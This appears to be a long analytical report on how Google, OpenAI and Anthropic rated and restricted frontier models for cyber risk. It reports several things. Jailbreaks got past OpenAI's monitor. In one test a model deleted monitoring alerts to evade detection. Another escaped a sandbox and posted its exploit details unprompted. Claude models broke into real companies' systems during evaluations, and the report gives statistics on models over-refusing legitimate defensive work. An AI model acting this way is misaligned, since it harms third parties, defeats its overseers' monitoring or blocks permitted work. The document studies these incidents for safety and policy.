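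Developers can reasonably wait until general availability to publish details that may still change, but they have much less reason to delay a risk rating, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Readers learned of the cyber alert in the June report, nearly three months after the launch, and that delay used up a large part of the lead time an alert is supposed to provide.

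Google's reporting was much shorter than Anthropic's, though length is a crude measure of quality. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on frontier risks in Anthropic's 122-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Google has since published more, first in the separate report for Gemini 3 Pro and then in a much longer one for Gemini 4.

### Gemini 4: defenders first

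Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) reported that the model went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 13 October, Google published a post on the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The full account, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is more than 90 pages long.

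The chapter on CBRN weapons assesses Argon against both the critical and the tracked level. It includes tests by outsiders and a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Deliberate underperformance could prevent an alert even when a model has passed the threshold. The cyber chapter also covers outside testing, as well as elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out as much of a model's ability as they can.

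A separate chapter covers the safeguards, including their resistance to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology. Google also describes a trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program. One of Google's critical capability levels applies when a model has substantially sped up AI progress. Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although some parts are becoming automated.

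Within weeks, on 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, only cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Eight days later, it released Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model for coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

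Thirteen days is enough time to find flaws in important software, but rarely enough to fix them and install the patches. The quick succession of models also raises the question of whether Carbon needed a new assessment under Google's rule for later versions. Google described Carbon as more capable than Argon in cybersecurity, so it appears to meet the rule's first condition. The second condition is that the gain undermines the case for accepting the risk, and outsiders can check that judgement only if Google publishes the new scores next to the thresholds it used.

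## GPT-5.3-Codex: the first High rating in cybersecurity and access for vetted defenders

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with the safeguards that its framework requires for a High rating in cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to need them. On the same day, OpenAI opened a programme that relaxes some of those safeguards for people who verify their identity. Google made a similar distinction between users almost eight months later, when it let cyber defenders use its Gemini 4 models before the public.

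### The climb in capture-the-flag scores

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, where a player can reach it only by breaking in. The player might have to exploit a website, work out how a compiled program operates, or crack a flawed cipher. Marking is easy because the player either produces the flag or doesn't. Every challenge in OpenAI's professional-level set requires at least two exploitation steps in a row.

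GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's cybersecurity challenges in August 2025. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

Players in such a challenge spend much of their time testing wrong guesses, running a tool and reading its output each time. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and the output of hacking tools quickly fills that space. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to get around this limit through compaction, in which the model condenses its work so far so that it can pursue one task coherently over millions of tokens. The two models also differed in other ways, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 49-point gain came from compaction. But an effect from compaction would be consistent with what Fouad Matin told Axios, that extended working time is the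 main driver of the risk.

The scores are less informative about reliability. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, so a model that usually fails can still pass.

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It described a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. This description is stricter than the Preparedness Framework's, under which targets need only be "reasonably hardened" or flaws "operationally relevant". OpenAI judged its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but still below High.

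### What GPT-5.3-Codex did in the tests

OpenAI used three tests for the February decision. One of them, capture the flag, shows whether a model has isolated technical skills on attack paths scripted in advance, but not whether it could run a campaign against a real organisation. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), gives the model a capture-the-flag score of 77.6%, against 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) the two models matched on the professional set. OpenAI may have used different challenges or settings for the two results.

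CVE-Bench is a public test built from real vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, giving the model a general goal but no source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI averaged the results of three attempts at each challenge instead of counting the best one. This measures consistency, which matters because an attacker who keeps failing is easier to notice. However, OpenAI's experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, and flaws in web applications usually matter less than flaws in an operating system.

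The simulated networks come closest to a real attack, because the model has to plan, break in, move between machines and reach an objective. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, including three that no earlier model had solved. In one of these, it had to recognise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, figure out how it worked and exploit it. Earlier models had done this only when OpenAI supplied the exact memory addresses. In another, the model kept control of a machine over a connection that repeatedly failed.

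The model also found routes that the designers had not intended. In a scenario about evading detection, it set off too many alerts and the environment blocked it. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and collected the flag. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model kept trying similar tricks without success and failed the scenario. This failure is important because an attacker needs to evade detection on a defended network, and the other simulated networks had no comparable monitoring.

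### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the preset thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI treated it as High on precautionary grounds, as it did GPT-5.4 Thinking a month later. The company said GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary "operational consistency", but the scores only partly support this explanation.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Simulated networks solved | Rating |
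|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 8 of 15 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 11 of 15 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | No published result | Below High |

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed it despite scoring slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex. Each score is based on 102 attempts, three at each of 34 challenges. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 88 attempts and GPT-5.4 mini in 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results on the simulated networks must therefore have been the main difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and the models that OpenAI treated as High.

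Those results are noisy too. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass about 56% of the time. This probably explains why GPT-5.3-Codex failed a scenario that the weaker GPT-5.2-Codex had solved. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise from eight to twelve, especially since some of the new successes required skills that OpenAI had not seen before.

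Outside evidence for the rating was mixed. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex and two predecessors on its own challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% at evasion. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had rated below High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may account for some of the gap, but one would expect a model that had just crossed the High threshold to outscore a model rated below it. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's long scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High rating a "conservative deployment posture" and found that the model was most useful to moderately skilled operators, and to experts on narrow subtasks.

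CAISI's testers got more impressive results when they used the model to look for new bugs in open-source and commercial software. It was still producing novel results after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, whereas Irregular had capped its runs at 1,000 turns. A model that does better with more time will look weaker in a short test, and a determined attacker would not stop at a fixed number of turns.

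Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the rating more firmly in public, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But the company's launch post acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. The evidence gave reason to suspect that the model was High but did not establish it. Treating it as High was still sensible because the new safeguards did not affect most programmers. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, says the company expected them to affect a very small portion of traffic.

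### The first High safeguards and their gaps

OpenAI sorts cyber requests into three classes. Low-risk dual use includes legitimate and educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning, and using agents to search for vulnerabilities. Harmful actions are unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as stealing credentials. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions and added a monitor to detect both harmful actions and high-risk dual use. Logged-in users had the advanced abilities by default, but those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI also sent some suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and delayed access through the API, the interface that lets other companies build the model into their products.

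The monitor's results show how hard it is to separate defence from attack by reading a conversation. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, it caught 88.8% of the model's high-risk or harmful answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in those classes, or about three false alarms for every correct flag. OpenAI chose this balance on purpose, and false alarms are presumably rarer in everyday traffic. But they create work for human reviewers, and OpenAI lists this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem among the remaining risks because it could delay the detection of a real attacker.

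People could also get past the monitor. Over 1,375 hours, hired testers found six jailbreaks that worked on all six of the forbidden requests in their test. AISI needed about ten hours to build one that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI had argued that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, and AISI's result weakens that argument. OpenAI's better argument is that it still monitors users who find one. Someone who repeats a forbidden request 200 times from one account gives OpenAI many chances to notice, if the monitor flags the attempts.

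OpenAI also reinterpreted its framework in the February card. The framework appeared to require safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called that wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that much autonomy.

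This reading has some logic, because a model that loses track after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long act of sabotage. But OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. GPT-5.3-Codex had just set a record on version 2.0 of that test, with 77.3% against 64.0% for its predecessor, and CAISI had watched it make progress for tens of hours. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, which it admitted would not be adequate protection if the framework's requirement applied. The July 2026 breakout from an internal evaluation involved a different model, but it was the kind of event the requirement was meant to prevent.

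### GPT-5.4 Thinking and the end of the tests

A month after GPT-5.3-Codex, which was built for programming, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with High safeguards for cybersecurity. The new model's scores closely matched those of GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI repeated the precautionary rating. Some later reports wrongly name GPT-5.6 Sol as the first such general-purpose model, but it came out months afterwards.

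The safeguards changed more than the rating did. OpenAI stopped sending suspicious requests to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages for customers outside the verification programme whose contracts prevent it from storing their data. For most other customers, it continued to monitor usage and act against accounts afterwards. The distinction makes sense because OpenAI cannot investigate a conversation later if it hasn't kept a copy.

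By September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, OpenAI had retired capture the flag and CVE-Bench, which it had used for the first High rating about seven months earlier, because they were saturated. High was also no longer limited to the most advanced models. In March OpenAI had judged GPT-5.4 mini to be below High, but in September it treated GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model, as High in cybersecurity, so safeguards first designed for one specialised product now have to work for Luna too.

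### How trusted access works

A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposed considering the person as well as the request. Individuals could verify their identity, and teams that needed even more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

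In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The approach was broader than Anthropic's partner programme for Claude Mythos Preview.

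OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes two requests that show what its models would do at different levels of access in May. OpenAI first asked GPT-5.5 to write a proof of concept for a published flaw in a popular web framework, which a security team might run against its own system to check that a patch works. The ordinary version declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks which version of the software is installed. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on the practice server.

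In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. In the Blue tier, general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for work such as triaging vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. The Red tier adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for customers who carry out penetration tests or develop exploits. Users in either tier may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to their own customers. The May rules also continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties.

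The entry requirements have become stricter. Under OpenAI's rules as of November 2026, an individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and the tasks they plan to do. OpenAI can still turn down an applicant who meets all these conditions. Red is open only to approved organisations and a few individuals with exceptional access.

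### What the completion figures reveal

For the Astra card, OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks with the standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue. The results are the clearest published measure of how much defensive work overlaps with offensive work.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% | 100% |
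| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

OpenAI chose these tasks to check whether its safeguards interfere with useful defensive work, and for proofs of concept they clearly do. A maintainer who needs to know whether a reported flaw is real will almost always fail to get a working demonstration from the public version of Astra, but will nearly always get one from the same model with Blue switched on. The model has the skill in both cases, and the safeguards account for almost all of the 90-point difference.

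Proofs of concept are affected so badly because attackers and defenders both need them, whereas a patch is of little use to an attacker. Blocking proofs of concept hinders novice attackers more than skilled ones, who can write an exploit by hand for a flaw the model has found. It also hinders defenders with little time more than those with large teams.

Blue still restricts advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine. In OpenAI's separate test of these requests, Astra with Blue fully completed 3.5%. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, 2.0% with Blue and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model. The gap between Blue and Red on these requests is about as wide as the gap between public access and Blue on less dangerous tasks.

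The Astra figures are for a configuration that OpenAI tested but Blue customers could not use in November. According to OpenAI, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra kept their standard safeguards under Blue at that time, and only Red customers got reduced refusals. OpenAI was working on extending reduced refusals to Blue customers. Until it does, a Blue customer who wants a proof of concept has to switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol.

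### Legitimate work that models refuse

Security staff complained about refusals long before Daybreak. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. AI models refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was much higher for two of the most important tasks, strengthening a system's defences (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%).

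Models refused 21.8% of requests in which users said they were authorised and 11.6% of the rest. People may mention authorisation mostly when they ask for something risky, which would explain part of the difference. To test this, Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to leave the claim out, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because they retried only refused requests, so the rate could not have risen. Still, mentioning authorisation apparently made the models more likely to refuse.

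The models in that study date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products, but the same complaint has continued with newer models. A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, accused the company of locking people out of the model through "false triggers about cybersecurity" until they showed identification. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

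A typed claim of authorisation is weak evidence, because a criminal can type the same sentence. The best argument for trusted access is that it relies on an identity check, which is harder to fake. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead suggests weighing what each request would contribute to an attack against its value to defenders, while also considering its technical complexity and how often legitimate users make it. This would not settle who should get a working exploit, but it could let everyone get help with tasks such as strengthening a system's defences without having to prove their identity.

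### Unequal access and stolen accounts

Refusals matter more as models find more software flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in one popular operating system kernel that could let an intruder gain higher privileges. Defenders who can use such a model will fix their software sooner than those who can't.

OpenAI says it wants to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and to use objective criteria. An identity check and a security key are objective, but OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which requires judgement and tends to favour large firms. According to Axios, companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM may build the models into their own security products. The Stack described the users of GPT-5.6-Cyber as an "inner circle". An independent researcher can't apply for Red.

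OpenAI also invites local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers to register for help finding and fixing flaws. In its project with Trail of Bits, experts check the findings before maintainers see them. For a volunteer with a long backlog, a checked report with a patch may be more useful than access to a stronger model, though it leaves the volunteer dependent on someone else's priorities.

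The argument for limiting access is that criminals have reason to steal any trusted account. Suppose ten thousand people have access and criminals take over one account in a thousand each year. Ten attackers would then have a model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI admitted a million people and the theft rate stayed the same, a thousand attackers would have one. A stolen Red account would also do more damage than a stolen Blue one, because Blue offers proofs of concept but few of the advanced techniques, while Red offers nearly all of them. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted accounts, and OpenAI had already warned in its February card that identity checks could fail and that banned users could return under new names.

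On this evidence, Blue should be easy to get. Its extra abilities are the ones defenders use most, many security teams need them, and the physical key makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. The stricter vetting for Red is also reasonable, because a key doesn't protect against a dishonest employee. Leaving Blue customers with the public version's refusals on the newest models is harder to justify, since it removes the middle option for people OpenAI has already checked.

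OpenAI applies its tightest controls to GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Cybersecurity checks* lists as Critical. Even organisations already in Red need separate approval to use it, and API requests must come from an approved internet address. These controls would block a thief with a stolen password, but they would also exclude a volunteer maintainer who works from home and has no organisation to apply through.

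## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld for its hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to selected organisations for defensive work, and said it did not plan a general release. During testing, the model had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. OpenAI, by contrast, reserved a few specialised models for vetted security teams but released its general-purpose ones to the public.

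Anthropic named the programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

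### What the model found and built

Anthropic's researchers describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each took a file, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to check the guess, and wrote a report with a proof of concept. A final copy filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

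A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. At that price, the Glasswing credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of the same size.

Anthropic estimated that the model had found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws. It based this partly on 198 reports reviewed by outside experts, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. One famous find was a faulty line in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem, but the researchers thought an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it.

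Anthropic was more worried by the exploits the model wrote than by the vulnerabilities it found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) names the exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. In one internal test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Claude Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

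In its best-known result, Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits against two for Opus 4.6, but the test was easier than attacking a real user's browser. It used the browser's script engine without the sandbox and other defences, according to Anthropic's system card. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since patched. Without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In separate work, it chained four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

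Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. It had not trained the model specifically to hack, so other developers who make the same kinds of improvements should expect similar ability.

### What outside testers measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the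 office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had given the newer version to its partners. AISI's April results therefore probably understated what the partners' model could do, as would a formal rating based on the earlier version.

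The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Anthropic's system card summarises results from other outside testers, who found that the model could escape badly configured sandboxes but that it discovered no new way out of a properly configured one with current patches.

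Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but the results are good evidence that Anthropic was right about exploits.

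### A release decision without a rating

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cybersecurity when the company decided to withhold the model. Version 3.0 lists four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. Version 3.1 took effect five days before the Glasswing announcement, and Anthropic's log of the changes includes no new threshold. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

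Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy, which did not cover the model's most important risk.

Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's Senate Bill 53, covers cyber offence and sorts capabilities into tiers. But the cyber chapter of the system card doesn't assign Mythos Preview to a tier or give a score that would have triggered the restriction.

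The scaling policy concerns existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while the compliance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A wave of break-ins could easily meet the framework's standard without approaching the scaling policy's, which is a fair reason to leave hacking out of the scaling policy. However, Anthropic weakened that argument in June, when it proposed regulating four categories of catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, one of the four was large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic cited Mythos Preview as evidence.

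Another reason for having no threshold is that a good one is hard to write. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that all the forum's member firms treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk but that thresholds can be difficult to set and test. For example, Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public hacking test, and Mythos Preview solved all of them in every attempt, so the test could no longer separate a strong model from a dangerous one. Anthropic learned much more by running the model on real software, where nobody could have set a passing score in advance.

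Early signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, to check that it would not damage internal systems. Researchers then spent several weeks searching real software for flaws, and Anthropic chose a limited release based on what they found.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was more cautious than its policy required. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to the public on the day it announced the model's High rating. The models were not equally capable, but the two cases show that a High rating does not guarantee a restricted release, and that a company can restrict a model that has no such rating. But a voluntary decision doesn't bind the company next time. Anthropic had not published a description of the ability that would lead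 it to restrict a model. Its condition for a wider release was also general. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Critics could have called it reckless to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but doing so would not have breached any cyber threshold Anthropic had set.

### From Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

The restriction on the original model lasted, but the public got a more capable successor about nine weeks later, behind classifiers.

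| 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners and other selected organisations | Monitoring, without automatic blocking |
| June | Fable 5 | Everyone | Classifiers; high-risk requests go to the older Opus 4.8 |
| June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview, among others | None of Fable's cyber blocking |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Everyone; vetted users | One model with stricter and looser safeguards |
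| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everyone; vetted users | The same division |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted misuse into three classes. The first covered activities that it expected to have almost no innocent use, such as making computer worms. The second was high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, and the third was common work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic monitored all three but blocked none, because it trusted the partners. It planned to block the first class and most of the second in models released to the public.

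Fable 5 put that plan into practice. ITPro reports that the model falls back to Opus 4.8 when it detects a possible high-risk use. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". That threshold was Anthropic's judgement about the models, since none of the policy changes it had logged by then added a cyber threshold.

Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, was somewhat better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On long attack scenarios built by Irregular, it completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The safety of Fable 5, the public version, therefore depends heavily on its classifiers and on how hard they are to jailbreak.

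Anthropic later drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. IT Brief New Zealand describes one of the scale's examples, Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to identify the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that does so today gives an attacker nothing new, since ordinary scanners can find it. Judging severity by what a jailbreak adds to existing tools makes sense for a single flaw. Its weakness for general skills is that the baseline moves, so a jailbreak that unlocks exploit-writing will count as less severe once more models can write exploits.

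Anthropic has also widened access for defenders. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a product that lets all of Anthropic's enterprise customers benefit from the model without using it directly. In October, the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers that security teams can apply for, and Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier. The program covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models, so Anthropic now offers professionals reduced blocking of cybersecurity work as a standing service instead of an exception for one model.

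### Four break-ins during tests

Checking users' identities does little to stop a model from causing harm on its own. In the April system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. People give a more capable model harder jobs and watch it less closely, so its rare failures can do more damage. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites.

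In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and disclosed it in September. Irregular, a testing partner, had built all the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

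| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached production data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
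| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

At first Anthropic saw these incidents as closer to operational failure than misalignment, and was encouraged that its newest model had stopped. In September it revised that view, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked like luck, because it continued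 the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

A better cyber rating would not have prevented these incidents. In the three cases disclosed in July, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that fall well below a threshold based on zero-days or hardened targets. One of the four models was an early version of Opus 4.6, which was much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's sabotage threshold would not have helped either, because it covers acts that substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

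How often harmful runs occur is also a poor guide to this kind of risk. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when it recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behaviour had looked rare mainly because the circumstances were rare. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take such an action about 30% of the time. These models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because they had never combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

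The incidents also expose a weakness in trusted access. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three attacks it studied in depth, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. But penetration testers do tell it to attack, and their work is one of the reasons for the access programme. Vetting makes it less likely that a user is a criminal, but an honest user's mistake is more likely to harm someone else when the classifiers are removed.

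Anthropic has since told its outside testers to state which systems are in scope, check that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access. At the end of August it was still preparing similar guidance for Mythos 5 customers. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR independently investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Separately, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test that deliberately provided internet access.

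### A head start or a sales pitch

Anthropic justifies the restriction by arguing that powerful security tools will eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release them carelessly. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* defends the decision on these grounds. He compares it with OpenAI's initial refusal in 2019 to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acted on a general worry about what the model might do, whereas Anthropic already had working exploits.

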